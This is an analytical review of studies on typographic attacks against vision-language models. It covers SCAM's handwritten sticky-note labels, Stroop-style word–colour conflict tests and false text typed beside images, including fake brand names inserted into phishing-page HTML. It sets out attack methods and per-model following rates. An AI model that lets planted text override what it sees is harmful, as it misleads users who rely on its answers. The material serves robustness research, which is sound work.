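Nine people took SCAM's 1,162 photographs with nine smartphones, in homes, in shops and around traffic signs. For each photograph, they wrote an English word on a sticky note and put it next to an object. The collection has 660 different object names and 206 different words, while RTA-100, the largest earlier collection of this kind, covers 100 objects and 100 words. The most common objects in SCAM (lamp, plant and bottle) appear 13 times each, and 437 of the object names appear only once. The words repeat more often, with "knife" on 24 notes and "truck" on 23.

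The words are unrelated to the objects beside them, so SCAM tests the milder kind of label, like the random wrong names that GPT-4V mostly resisted in 2024. A note reading "watch" beside a clock would presumably cause more errors than one reading "taxi".

Some of the words do not name things. "Slow" is on 20 notes, and "wet" and "slippery" also appear, probably because the team wanted words from road traffic. The question asks which entity the picture shows, so a model could reject "slow" from the wording alone. If such pictures are easier than the rest, the average over all 1,162 pictures slightly understates the effect of an ordinary noun.

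The published word list also contains "curtaxin", "mountaxin" and "staxirs", which look like "curtain", "mountain" and "stairs" with every "tai" replaced by "taxi". If the answer options used the same spellings, they didn't match the handwriting. None of the three is among the 15 most common words, so this can affect at most 39 pictures.

Each photograph exists in three versions. The original has the handwritten note. For the clean version, called NoSCAM, the team painted over the word in the note's own colour, leaving a blank note. For the printed version, called SynthSCAM, they typed the same word onto the blank note in a standard font and the colour of the original ink. The object and lighting are the same in all three versions, and the note covers the same part of the scene, so a fall in accuracy between the clean and handwritten versions must come from the writing.

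### Two options and a few stray replies

Westerhoff and colleagues used the two-option question from the clock trial and randomized the order of the options. They accepted a letter alone, a letter with brackets or other punctuation, or the written name of either option. Fewer than 1% of replies took any other form.

The paper does not state how these stray replies were scored. If they counted as wrong answers, subtracting the labelled accuracy from 100 would overstate the following rate by up to one point.

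The published scores suggest that the team left stray replies out of the total. Westerhoff and colleagues asked the models the same question about RTA-100, which has 1,000 photographs, so a score over the full set would be a multiple of 0.1%. Gemma 3 4B scored 60.66%, which is 606 out of 999. LLaVA-Llama3 8B, a LLaVA model built on Meta's Llama 3, scored 41.83%, which matches 417 out of 997. The SCAM scores have the same pattern. Of the 24 clean and handwritten scores in the table below, 18 match a whole number of pictures out of 1,162, four others match a whole number out of 1,161, and the last two match slightly smaller totals.

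With the stray replies left out, the following rate is simply 100 minus the labelled accuracy.

### The scores

All figures are percentages except the drop, which is in percentage points. In model names, a number followed by B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, handwritten word | Following rate, handwritten word | Drop, handwritten word | Following rate, printed word |
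|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.09 | 39.50 | 60.50 | 58.59 | 55.96 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.14 | 52.02 | 47.98 | 47.12 | 35.20 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.88 | 58.00 | 42.00 | 40.88 | 44.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.24 | 58.05 | 41.95 | 39.19 | 35.20 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.50 | 58.43 | 41.57 | 39.07 | 38.55 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.88 | 71.01 | 28.99 | 27.87 | 25.35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.42 | 81.67 | 18.33 | 15.75 | 16.35 |
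| GPT-4o mini | 99.40 | 84.68 | 15.32 | 14.72 | 12.91 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 98.97 | 84.85 | 15.15 | 14.11 | 14.89 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.23 | 88.12 | 11.88 | 11.10 | 12.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 | 8.87 | 8.18 | 9.72 |
| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 5.42 |

Without the handwritten label, all twelve models were right at least 97% of the time, so the question is easy. In the 2024 tests on breeds and aircraft, models were often unsure even before anyone added a label. Because baseline accuracy is so high here, the following rate and the accuracy drop nearly agree, differing by at most 2.8 points (for Gemma 3 4B).

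Four of the models scored between 52% and 59% on the handwritten pictures, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The same models were almost always right when only the writing was missing, so they were not guessing. Gemma 3 12B chose the object for 1,152 of the clean pictures and 604 of the handwritten ones. LLaVA-Llama3 8B scored well below 50%, so the written word usually influenced its answers more than the object did.

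The commercial models did much better, but their errors also came mostly from the writing. GPT-4o was wrong on 6 clean pictures and 37 with handwritten labels, and Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong on 8 and 103. Claude made more errors even though its version is newer, dating from May 2025 compared with August 2024 for GPT-4o.

The text of the published paper doesn't always match this table. Westerhoff and colleagues write that the five weakest models lost more than 40 to 60 points, but the table shows losses of 39 to 59. They put Llama 4 Scout's loss at about 15 points, alongside GPT-4o mini's, but the table shows 11.1. They also count eleven chat models in one place but list twelve in the table. The table is more reliable because its scores correspond to whole numbers of pictures, as real counts should.

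### Sampling error

The 95% margin of error on a rate p measured on 1,162 pictures is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 1162). That is 2.9 points either way for a rate near 50%, 2 points near 15%, and 1 point near 3%. A difference between two models has to exceed their combined margin to be meaningful, which is about 4 points when both rates are near 50% and about 3 points when both are near 15%.

By this standard, Gemma 3 4B, LLaVA-1.6 7B and LLaVA-1.6 13B are indistinguishable, at about 42% each. LLaVA-1.6 34B and GPT-4o mini differ by two right answers, 986 to 984. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o differ by 5.7 points, which is three times the margin for rates that low.

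These margins are approximate. Comparisons between models are probably a little more precise than the formula implies, because every model answered questions about the same pictures. Repeating words across pictures reduces precision. If "knife" is an unusually misleading word, for example, the 24 pictures that use it all become harder, so the collection is effectively smaller.

The formula also covers only the choice of pictures, not the size of the notes, which probably matters too. Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 CLIP-type matching networks, which became less accurate as the note took up more of the picture. They did not report this relation for the chat models, but Cheng and colleagues had already found that larger letters misled LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP more often. Bigger notes would probably produce higher rates for the same twelve models.

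### Handwriting against print

Almost every earlier rate for a chat model came from printed labels. The printed version of SCAM made it possible to check whether those rates help predict the rates for real notes in front of a camera.

On average, the twelve chat models followed handwritten labels 28.0% of the time and printed ones 25.6%. Print affected the matching networks more than handwriting did. Their accuracy fell by an average of 36 points with printed words and 26 with handwritten ones. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that printed labels are a reliable stand-in for real handwritten ones, which seems right for averages over many pictures and several chat models.

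The agreement is weaker for individual pictures. Of the 1,162 pictures, the average chat model followed both forms of the word on 201, only the handwritten form on 124, only the printed form on 96, and neither on 741. The two versions led to the same outcome on 81% of pictures, but some of that is coincidence. Even if a model's errors on the two versions were unrelated, the rates in the table would make them agree on about 66%. So a picture that misleads a model in one form is more likely to mislead it in the other, but testers can't assume it will.

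Results from printed words were also a less reliable guide to handwriting for some individual models. Gemma 3 12B followed the handwritten word on 48.0% of pictures and the printed word on 35.2%. GPT-4o had 37 overrides from handwriting and 63 from print.

It is unclear why Gemma 3 12B did so much worse with handwriting. Poor legibility should have helped it, because a model can't follow words it can't read. The handwritten words may fill more of the note than the typed ones, but the team did not report letter sizes.

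The typed words in SCAM sit on the same sticky note as the handwritten ones, next to the object, whereas the 2024 tests put them over the photograph or in its margin. SCAM shows that whether the words are typed or handwritten matters little on average, but it doesn't test the effect of their position.

### Whether larger models resist better

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be more robust, but that size alone does not determine the result. Their table allows size comparisons within three families: LLaVA-1.6 and Gemma 3 at three sizes each, and GPT-4o against GPT-4o mini. For the two open families, Westerhoff and colleagues' results on RTA-100 provide a second measurement, on photographs taken by others.

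| Model | Backbone | Following rate, SCAM | Following rate, RTA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | Mistral or Vicuna | 41.57 | 48.80 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | Vicuna | 42.00 | 44.00 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | Yi | 15.15 | 18.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma | 41.95 | 39.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Gemma | 47.98 | 49.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma | 18.33 | 21.90 |

LLaVA-1.6 did no better on SCAM at 13B than at 7B. On RTA-100, the 13B model did better by 4.8 points, barely outside the margin of error for 1,000 pictures. The 34B model's rate was less than half the 13B model's on both collections.

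Gemma 3 12B was more accurate than the 4B model on clean images, but it followed the handwritten word more often, by 6 points on SCAM and 10 on RTA-100. Both differences exceed the margin of error. On the printed version of SCAM, the two models each gave 753 right answers, so the 12B model's disadvantage seems to be limited to handwriting. With the 27B model, the rate of following the handwritten word fell by about 30 points on SCAM and 28 on RTA-100.

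The two families show a similar pattern, and the other open models fit it. The five open models of 13B or less had following rates from 42% to 61%, with no sign of improvement with size. The three of 27B or more had rates from 15% to 29%. Within this size range, the results suggest a sudden drop somewhere between 13B and 27B rather than a steady decline. With only eight models from a handful of makers, though, the drop could be an accident of which models the team chose.

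Increasing model size beyond the step did not help either. Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, the largest open model whose size is in its name, followed the word on 29.0% of pictures, almost twice as often as LLaVA-1.6 34B. The 14-point gap is far too large to be sampling error.

Westerhoff and colleagues describe Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o mini as smaller models and use them as evidence that larger models do better. But Scout is probably not small in the sense that matters for this argument, because they ran it on the same kind of 80-gigabyte graphics card as Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, while every LLaVA and Gemma model ran on a 40-gigabyte card. Scout's following rate was 11.9%, well under half that of Llama 3.2 Vision 90B. Both models come from Meta, and Scout is the later release, so changes in how Meta built and trained its models are as good an explanation for the difference as size.

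GPT-4o followed the word on 3.2% of pictures and GPT-4o mini on 15.3%. This nearly fivefold difference is the largest relative difference within any of the three families. OpenAI does not publish either model's parameter count, so the only evidence about size is the word "mini" in the name. Claude Sonnet 4's parameter count is also unpublished, though the team calls the model "presumably much larger" than the open models.

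### Size and backbone change together

The LLaVA comparison is also hard to interpret because the rate fell only between the 13B and 34B models, which are built on different language models. The 13B model uses Vicuna and the 34B model uses Yi, which different developers trained on different data, so the drop could come from the change of language model rather than the increase in size. The 2024 comparison by Cheng and colleagues has the same weakness, so its agreement with SCAM doesn't show which change lowered the rate. The 7B model has two releases, one with Mistral and one with Vicuna, and it's unclear from the SCAM table which one the team ran.

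LLaVA-Llama3 8B is about as large as LLaVA-1.6 7B but followed the handwritten word 19 points more often, a far bigger difference than the one between 7B and 13B. This suggests how much the backbone and its training can matter at a fixed size.

The Gemma comparison is cleaner, because Google released the three sizes together as one family. The fall of 30 points from 12B to 27B is probably the best evidence in SCAM that size, or something else Google changes along with size, makes models less susceptible to labels. The rise from 4B to 12B deserves the same weight, because it comes from the same family.

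The 34B version of LLaVA-1.6 followed the notes less often than the smaller versions, even though it was better at reading text. Westerhoff and colleagues collected scores on TextVQA, a standard test with questions about text in photographs: 63.8% and 65.2% for the 7B versions, 66.9% for the 13B version and 69.3% for the 34B version. This suggests that the larger models don't do better simply because they read worse, as MiniGPT-4 seems to have done, but the evidence is indirect because TextVQA doesn't use sticky notes.

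Better reading does not necessarily protect a model, though. Westerhoff and colleagues mention a contrary result from Kimura and colleagues (2024), who found that models that read better were more susceptible to a related attack, in which text in a picture replaces the user's instructions.

### The vision encoder

All the LLaVA models in SCAM share one vision encoder, OpenAI's CLIP. When used alone to match pictures to the same two candidates, this encoder chose the label word for 66% of the handwritten pictures, one of the worst results among the 99 networks in the study. In the 2025 release, Westerhoff and colleagues concluded that chat models inherit their weakness from the encoder.

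The scores support a weaker version of this. All four LLaVA models followed the word less often than their encoder did alone, at rates from 15% to 61%. Because they share an encoder, that spread must come from the backbone or the training. CLIP also can't account for the result of Gemma 3 12B, which did worse than all three sizes of LLaVA-1.6, because the team identifies CLIP as the encoder of the LLaVA models only. Among the 99 matching networks, the team found no visible relation between size and accuracy drop, so any protection from size appears to come from the language side.

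The team also tested whether a more robust encoder would make the chat model more robust. They trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 7B with an encoder that, on its own, chose the object for 75% of the handwritten pictures, compared with 34% for the original encoder. The resulting chat model was no more robust. It chose the object for 45.5% of the handwritten pictures, compared with 54.7% for the original LLaVA-1.5 7B, and its accuracy on clean pictures was 89.7% instead of 97.2%. Handwritten labels lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both models, 44 points in the new one and 42 in the original.

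This small experiment used one backbone and two encoders, and the team did not tune the training for the new encoder. The new model's lower clean accuracy and general test scores suggest that it was worse overall. The experiment doesn't rule out that a better encoder would help in a well-trained model. In the published version, Westerhoff and colleagues softened their claim to say that chat models' weakness *appears* to carry over from the encoder.

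### A warning in the prompt

Westerhoff and colleagues also added the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question, but the results were largely the same. BLISS, the Berlin association to which most of the team belongs, notes on the project's website that this doesn't rule out a prompt that works.

The result agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warning helped LLaVA-1.5 little unless the model also described the picture before answering. In SCAM, the models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not describe the picture first. Some of the rates in the table could well fall if the models could answer at length, and the high rates of the small LLaVA models seem most likely to, but the team did not test this.

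## 2025 to 2026: object-word and colour-word tests on open models

Psychologists have studied how written words interfere with naming since the 1930s. From 2025, several teams gave chat models versions of the Stroop test, the ink-naming task that Goh and colleagues had already tried on CLIP. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that people in the original experiment took 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 conflicting words, such as "red" printed in green, which was 74% longer than the 63.3 seconds they took to name 100 plain coloured squares. When people read the words aloud instead, the ink colour made no difference. Interference is small in children who can't read yet and grows as reading becomes automatic.

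In the object version, a picture replaces the ink colour, for example a tennis racket with the word "skateboard" over it. Typographic attacks use the same kind of picture, but Stroop researchers compare it with something else.

### What matching trials add

Earlier tests compared the labelled picture with a clean one. A Stroop test compares the conflicting picture with a matching one, where the text is correct. The matching racket has "tennis racket" in the same place and lettering. The difference in accuracy is called the congruency effect. Because both pictures contain text, the effect must come from what the word means, not from letters covering the object or the mere presence of writing. The blank notes in SCAM ruled out the covering but not the presence of writing.

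A matching word helps the model, so congruency effects tend to be larger than accuracy drops. If a model names 90% of clean pictures correctly, 98% of matching ones and 75% of conflicting ones, its accuracy drop is 15 points, but its congruency effect is 23 points because the matching word added 8. Ranking one model by its accuracy drop and another by its congruency effect would therefore be misleading.

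A model that only reads the text would get every matching trial right and every conflicting trial wrong, so a high score on matching trials is poor evidence that a model can see.

### The 47-model study

*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2025) tested 47 models on a range of conflict tasks. The figures here come from a revision of early 2026. The paper describes the models only in outline, as open ones with 1 to 110 billion parameters plus some commercial ones. Its tables average over all 47, so they give no rate for Qwen-VL, Gemma or any other family.

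Some of the tests are classic laboratory ones. The Stroop test uses 15 colours, with questions about either the ink or the word. In the flanker test, the model names the middle symbol in a row and must ignore the others. The other tests use realistic pictures. The object test has 3,104 questions. Another 1,170 questions are about attributes, such as whether a person looks happy or a cake looks plain, and a description written on the picture contradicts what it shows. A small set of 136 questions has no misleading text. For example, the picture might show a giraffe in the ocean and the question might be about the animal's natural habitat.

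For part of the object test, the team used one of Google's image generators to draw an object such as a car, write "This is a truck" on its body, and then change only the last word to "car". A reviewer answered each question without seeing the first annotator's answer, and the team settled any disagreements.

The table gives mean accuracy across the 47 models, in percent. In the harder "squared" versions, the answer options also contain a conflict.

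| Test | Matching | Conflicting | Fall in points | Matching, harder version | Conflicting, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour word, name the ink | 96.8 | 93.1 | 3.7 | 59.1 | 36.6 |
| Object, text worked into its surface | 86.4 | 85.1 | 1.3 | 64.3 | 37.2 |
| Object, one word over the picture | 97.7 | 81.3 | 16.4 | 71.9 | 26.5 |
| Object, sentence over the picture | 97.7 | 82.5 | 15.2 | 70.3 | 28.0 |
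| Object, sentence below the picture | 97.6 | 81.0 | 16.6 | 71.8 | 27.6 |
| Attribute | 97.1 | 56.2 | 40.9 | 73.7 | 33.7 |

In the standard versions, scores fell by 3.7 points with colour words, which is within what chance could produce across 47 models. Scores for objects with a separate word or sentence fell by about 16 points, whether the sentence was over the picture or below it. Scores for attributes fell the most. Whether a face looks elated or miserable is a matter of judgement, so the picture probably leaves a model less certain than a photograph of a car does. GPT-4V showed the same tendency in 2024, when it resisted random labels but not the names of lookalikes.

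Text worked into an object's surface had almost no effect, although it should be the most realistic case. Accuracy was only 86.4% even when the text was correct, perhaps because the models often failed to read it or because the generated pictures were harder to recognise.

The scene in a picture can also mislead a model. Accuracy on the habitat questions fell by 25.8 points when the scene contradicted what the model should know about the animal.

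These numbers are only a rough guide to override rates. The object test includes questions about the word as well as the object, and the table does not separate them. If the 81.3% includes questions to which the written word was the right answer, the models probably did worse than that when they had to name the object. Wang and colleagues also report overall averages of 85.2% on matching trials and 56.7% on conflicting ones, while a plain average of the table's 19 rows gives 80.5% and 58.8%. The rows cover different numbers of questions, which may explain the difference. Their stated total of 4,410 questions counts only the realistic ones and omits 2,732 from the classic tests.

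### Reading well is not overriding

Wang and colleagues also compared each model's accuracy in reporting the word and the object. Of the 47 models, 35 did better on the word, and mean accuracy was 82.0% for words and 72.1% for objects. If each model were equally likely to do better on either, 35 or more would do better on the word less than once in a thousand tries, although models that share a maker or a backbone are not independent.

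This compares two skills on separate questions, while an override happens within a single question. A model could read every word correctly, recognise 72% of objects, and never override, if its errors were all confusions between similar objects. Another could read 82% of words and recognise 90% of objects, and every one of its errors could be an override. The second model would have the bigger problem with labels, although the first has the bigger advantage in reading over object recognition.

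The 9.9-point gap makes overrides more likely in general, since a model that reads better than it recognises gets a more reliable signal from the text. But the gap can't be converted into a following rate. The classic test shows how loosely the two are connected, because on conflicting trials the models named the ink correctly 93.1% of the time and the word 93.8%.

### Model size and conflict errors

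The study's title attributes fewer conflict errors to more computation, and the evidence is a set of plots of accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters. Wang and colleagues report that on the standard tests, larger models scored about the same on matching and conflicting trials, while smaller models did much worse on the conflicting ones. They do not give a slope or a correlation for the effect of size, so readers can judge its strength only from the plots. The study's correlation of 0.611 is between the models' scores for reporting words and their scores for reporting objects.

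The pattern reversed on the harder versions. On conflicting trials, small models performed at chance, as if they were guessing, while larger ones fell below chance. Up to a point, then, larger models gave the misleading answer more often. The team compares a model's number of parameters to the time people have when they must answer at a fixed moment. People guess when they have very little time, give the tempting wrong answer when they have slightly more, and answer correctly only when they have more still.

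The analogy may be correct, but this study did not vary the amount of computation given to any one model. As with the LLaVA models in SCAM, the larger models differ from the smaller ones in more than size. A dip followed by a recovery would also explain why the middle size of Gemma 3 did worst on SCAM's handwritten notes, but with three sizes from one family, many other explanations would fit just as well.

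### Two colour words in one picture

In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) tested whether an earlier conflict changes how 13 open models from the Gemma, InternVL, Molmo and Qwen families respond to a later one. Each picture had two colour words, side by side or one above the other, in six possible colours. Hu instructed the models to name both ink colours in exactly two words and not to read the words, which is much less ambiguous than most questions in this field.

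Each arrangement had 630 pictures. In 120 of them a matching word came before a conflicting one, and in 360 both words conflicted. For every picture, Hu measured the probability that the model gave to the correct second colour. In 12 of the 13 models, that probability was higher when both words conflicted than when only the second did. People show the same effect, which psychologists call conflict adaptation.

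Qwen2.5-VL 72B was the exception, probably because the test was too easy. Both it and the 32B version named every colour correctly in every condition.

The size of the effect is clearest in InternVL3.5 4B. It made Stroop errors on 17.5% of conflicting second words that followed a matching word (21 of 120 pictures) and on 2.5% of those that followed another conflicting word (9 of 360). This is a sevenfold difference with the same model, instructions and type of word. The error rate over all conflicting second words was 6.3%, but this figure depends on how many pictures of each kind the test contains. Hu cautions that the effect may not be adaptation in the human sense, since a conflicting first word might simply make the task clearer to the model.

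Hu then searched the same model's language backbone for the part that deals with conflict, using a tool that breaks a network's activity into many small features. He found a group of features in layers 24 and 25 that was more active after a conflict. When he switched this group off, errors on conflict trials rose from 17.5% to 59.2% after a matching word and from 2.5% to 20.8% after a conflict, while errors on matching trials hardly changed. The tool was trained on the plain language model inside InternVL, not on InternVL itself, so the features are approximate. Still, this is better evidence than most that the backbone helps to settle the conflict, and it fits with Liu and colleagues' finding that silencing text-sensitive heads in vision encoders helped little.

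### The six-model study and its question

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, used the simplest pictures of any of these studies. Their 100 images show each of ten colour words in each of ten ink colours on a white background, so word and ink conflict in 90 of them. The models could answer freely, and the team sorted the replies by whether they named only the ink colour, only the word, both, or neither.

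The team asked five of the models "What color is the word in this image?" and gave the sixth, Qwen2-VL, more explicit instructions. The parameter counts are the team's approximate figures.

| Model | Parameters | Replies to the 90 conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| GIT | 0.4 billion | Neither colour on 17 (18.9%), the rest split between ink and word |
| Kosmos-2 | 1 billion | Never the ink |
| InstructBLIP | 7 billion | Ink on 26 (28.9%) |
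| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 billion | Ink on 49 (54.4%), more often than the word |
| BLIP-2 | 13 billion | Both colours on 28 (31.1%), otherwise mostly the word |
| Qwen2-VL | 7 billion | Ink on 28 (31.1%) or 54 (60.0%), depending on the instruction |

The question in Teker and colleagues' colour-word test can mean "what colour is the ink?" or "what colour does the word name?". They call it "intentionally underspecified", but they also say the instruction explicitly asks for the ink colour, and they count only that answer as correct. These two descriptions contradict each other. A model that answers "blue" for the word BLUE in red ink might be following the text against the visual evidence, or it might have taken the question to be about the colour the word names.

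Five models got a loosely worded question, so there is no way to tell how many of their word answers were errors. This considerably weakens the result as a measure of how often text overrides the picture. The team's finding that most models name the word is safer as a description of behaviour than as a failure rate.

The ambiguity may matter less than it seems, though, because newer models rarely misinterpret the question. *What Color Is the Text?* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed models pictures of colour words and used its title, a very similar question, as the typed prompt. All but one of the models answered with the written word in fewer than 15% of replies. Teker and colleagues tested mostly older models, and some were captioning models that were never trained to follow instructions closely.

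Qwen2-VL provides the stronger evidence that models don't answer with the written word just because they misunderstand the question. When instructed to ignore the word and give only the ink colour, it answered correctly 31.1% of the time. With a shorter question about the ink colour that didn't mention the word, it answered correctly 60.0% of the time. The team suggests that mentioning the word drew the model's attention to it.

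Teker and colleagues then tried nine wordings on all 100 images, and the share of ink answers ranged from 24% to 97%. These shares are whole percentages, which suggests that they include the ten matching images. If the model got all ten right, the range on the conflicting images alone was about 16% to 97%. They attribute the differences to how specific the wording is, but that doesn't fully explain the results. Asking for the colour of "the letters in this picture" gave 97%, and asking the model to state "the ink color of the letters" gave 37%.

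The team also claims that scale and instruction tuning reduce interference, but the evidence is thin. They call Qwen2-VL the largest of the six models, although their own list puts BLIP-2 at nearly twice its size. They also asked Qwen2-VL different questions from the other five, and on one of those questions it named the ink colour less often than LLaVA-1.6 did. They leave comparing sizes within one model family to future work.

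### Larger models in the same family

Zhao and colleagues provide such comparisons, although they were not studying model size. They used 59 colour names, including unusual ones such as "denim" and "bronze". They either typed the question or put it in the picture in black letters, with a typed message that only told the model to answer it. They also separated pairs of similar colours from pairs that are easier to tell apart, with 200 pictures of each. The table shows the following rate in percent.

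| Model | Typed question, distinct colours | Typed question, similar colours | Question in picture, distinct colours | Question in picture, similar colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0 | 2.5 | 43.5 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.5 | 10.0 | 45.0 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 4.5B | 1.0 | 3.0 | 47.5 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 27B | 14.5 | 3.5 | 70.5 | 62.5 |
| Qianfan-VL 3B | 3.0 | 9.0 | 67.0 | 72.0 |
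| Qianfan-VL 8B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 80.5 | 83.5 |

The larger model followed the word more often in all twelve comparisons, and by more than ten points in six of them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if larger models simply followed the word less. The result is compatible with the dip that Wang and colleagues describe, if these models are large enough to read well and still too small to ignore the word. Three pairs of models are too few to establish that.

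The high rates in the last two columns need careful interpretation. The picture contains a question followed by a colour word, so a model that copies the word may be treating it as the answer already given. And when the ink and the word are similar colours, the word can be an acceptable name for the ink, so a reply that matches the word isn't clearly an override.

Accuracy was very low, mostly below 12%, because a model that answers "blue" for denim counts as wrong. When Zhao and colleagues grouped the 59 names into 11 basic colours, average accuracy with the question in the picture rose from 6.3% to 38.4%, while the following rate stayed at 21.6%. They also did a separate analysis of the pictures whose exact colour a model had named when the question was typed. Five open models gave the written word on 51.9% of these when the question was in the picture (95% interval 35.4% to 66.8%). The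 interval is wide because each model contributed only 14 to 23 pictures per difficulty level.

On the distinct colours, a prompt that explained the Stroop trap reduced how often Qwen3-VL 8B answered with the written word from 44.5% to 4.0%. Accuracy rose only from 0.5% to 3.0%, because when the model stopped answering with the word, it nearly always gave another wrong answer.

### Qwen-VL across versions and sizes

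These colour-word tests cover three generations of Qwen-VL, each in a different study. Qwen2-VL 7B named the ink on between a sixth and nearly all of the conflicting images, depending on the wording. An appendix by Teker and colleagues reports an even lower figure, with answers matching the ink on 13 of 100 images. If those 13 include the 10 images where word and ink agree, the model named the ink on only 3 of the 90 conflicting ones. Qwen2.5-VL at 32B and 72B made no errors on Hu's two-word pictures. Qwen3-VL 8B followed the word on at most 2% of pictures when Zhao and colleagues typed the question, and on 44.5% to 51% when they put the question in the picture.

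The Qwen2.5-VL models did better than the Qwen2-VL model, but they were also several times larger and had stricter instructions, so these results can't separate the effects of version, size and wording. Some of the progress may be real, since a model that gets every trial right can't have a serious problem with that task. Comparing the 32B and 72B models doesn't show whether size mattered, because both had perfect scores.

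With a typed question, the commercial model Qwen3-VL-Plus followed the word on 16.5% of the distinct colours and 34.5% of the similar ones. That was far more often than the open 8B model and more than any other model in the study, so this result also doesn't fit a pattern of steady progress.

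## 2025 to 2026: contradicting text in the question instead of the picture

The label tests and the Stroop tests put the misleading word inside the picture. In 2025 and 2026, several teams instead typed the false statement beside an unaltered picture, as a caption, a short passage or a claim from the user. In the clock trial, that would mean removing the note and typing "this is a photograph of a taxi" above the question.

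A typed statement reaches the language backbone directly, while a word in the picture must first pass through the vision encoder and the projection layer. MiniGPT-4 probably resisted labels in pictures because it read them badly, but no model has trouble reading what the user types.

The sensible response to a typed contradiction may also be different. A note beside a clock is part of the scene, whereas a typed statement comes from the user or from material the user has supplied, and developers train chat models to use both. If a user writes that the blurry animal in the corner is her cat, the model should usually accept this. So some of the answers counted as errors in these tests come from a habit that is useful elsewhere. A typed statement also has more room for an argument than a sticky note does.

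For these reasons, rates for typed text should not be pooled with rates for words in the picture. The average would depend mainly on how many studies of each kind it included.

### "Blind faith in text"

The phrase comes from *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten models on 5,500 questions. Of these, 1,000 each were about everyday photographs, scanned documents and maths problems with figures. The other 2,500 asked which brand a web page belonged to, using screenshots from a phishing collection.

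For the first three kinds, GPT-4o wrote a true and a false description of each picture, and either was enough to answer the question without the picture. One question was about the green vegetable on a pizza, which was pepper, but the false description mentioned broccoli florets. For the web pages, the team inserted the name of an invented brand into the page's HTML code, which the model received as text. Every question also had a version in which the text was an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. A sentence before the text warned the model that the text might contain errors.

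The team asked the model each question with the picture alone, the text alone, and both. They kept the questions where the picture-only and text-only answers differed, and checked which of the two answers the model gave when it had both sources. The text preference ratio is the number of these final answers that match the text-only answer, divided by the number that match either the text-only or the picture-only answer.

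This ratio differs from a following rate because it leaves out every answer that matches neither source. Suppose a model faces 100 conflicts and answers from the picture on 30, from the text on 20, and with something else on 50. Its ratio is 20 / (20 + 30) = 40%, although it followed the text on 20% of the conflicts.

The table gives accuracy on the everyday photographs and the text preference ratio on all four tasks, both in percent. Every column except the first shows results with false text. Deng and colleagues call the LLaVA-1.6 models by their other name, LLaVA-NeXT.

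| Model | Accuracy, no added text | Accuracy, false text | Ratio, photographs | Ratio, documents | Ratio, maths | Ratio, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 80.3 | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 | 47.7 | 77.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
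| Molmo 7B | 76.3 | 49.3 | 59.4 | 57.2 | 60.6 | 60.4 |
| Phi-3.5 | 75.7 | 35.2 | 74.1 | 40.5 | 80.2 | 50.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 59.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 81.0 | 37.6 | 74.4 | 86.8 | 80.8 | 40.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 | 82.7 | 67.6 | 23.5 |

On the photographs, seven of the ten models answered from the text in more than half of the counted conflicts, though GPT-4o mini was only just above half. "Blind faith" fairly describes the behavior of LLaVA-1.6 7B, but not that of Claude Sonnet, which was slightly more accurate with the false text than without it. An unrelated Wikipedia passage raised Claude's score by 4 points, so the extra text seems to have helped for some reason other than its content.

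The ratio alone can hide a large loss of accuracy. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL 7B have similar ratios on photographs, 27% and 29%, but GPT-4o lost 7.6 points of accuracy and Qwen2-VL lost 34.7. Qwen2-VL probably gave many answers that matched neither source word for word, and the ratio excludes those.

The ratio also depends heavily on the task. For most models it was highest on maths, the task where they did worst from the picture alone, with accuracies between 34% and 59%. This resembles the 2024 result that labels did most harm when the picture left the model unsure. On the web pages, four of the five models with low ratios were commercial. The invented brand name may have been easy to reject because the question also warned about adversarial attacks.

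Text can also lower accuracy without the model adopting what it says. With the unrelated Wikipedia passages, LLaVA-1.6 7B recognised the brand on 16.3% of the web pages, down from 78.6% with the screenshot alone. The false brand name lowered accuracy far less.

Deng and colleagues found that telling Qwen2-VL 7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%, while putting the text before the picture raised the ratio of Phi-3.5. Models tended to keep their picture-only answer when they were confident of it and unsure of their text-only answer, and to keep the text-only answer when the reverse was true. A cue-combination account of October 2026 builds on this by separating the strength of the evidence from a bias towards text.

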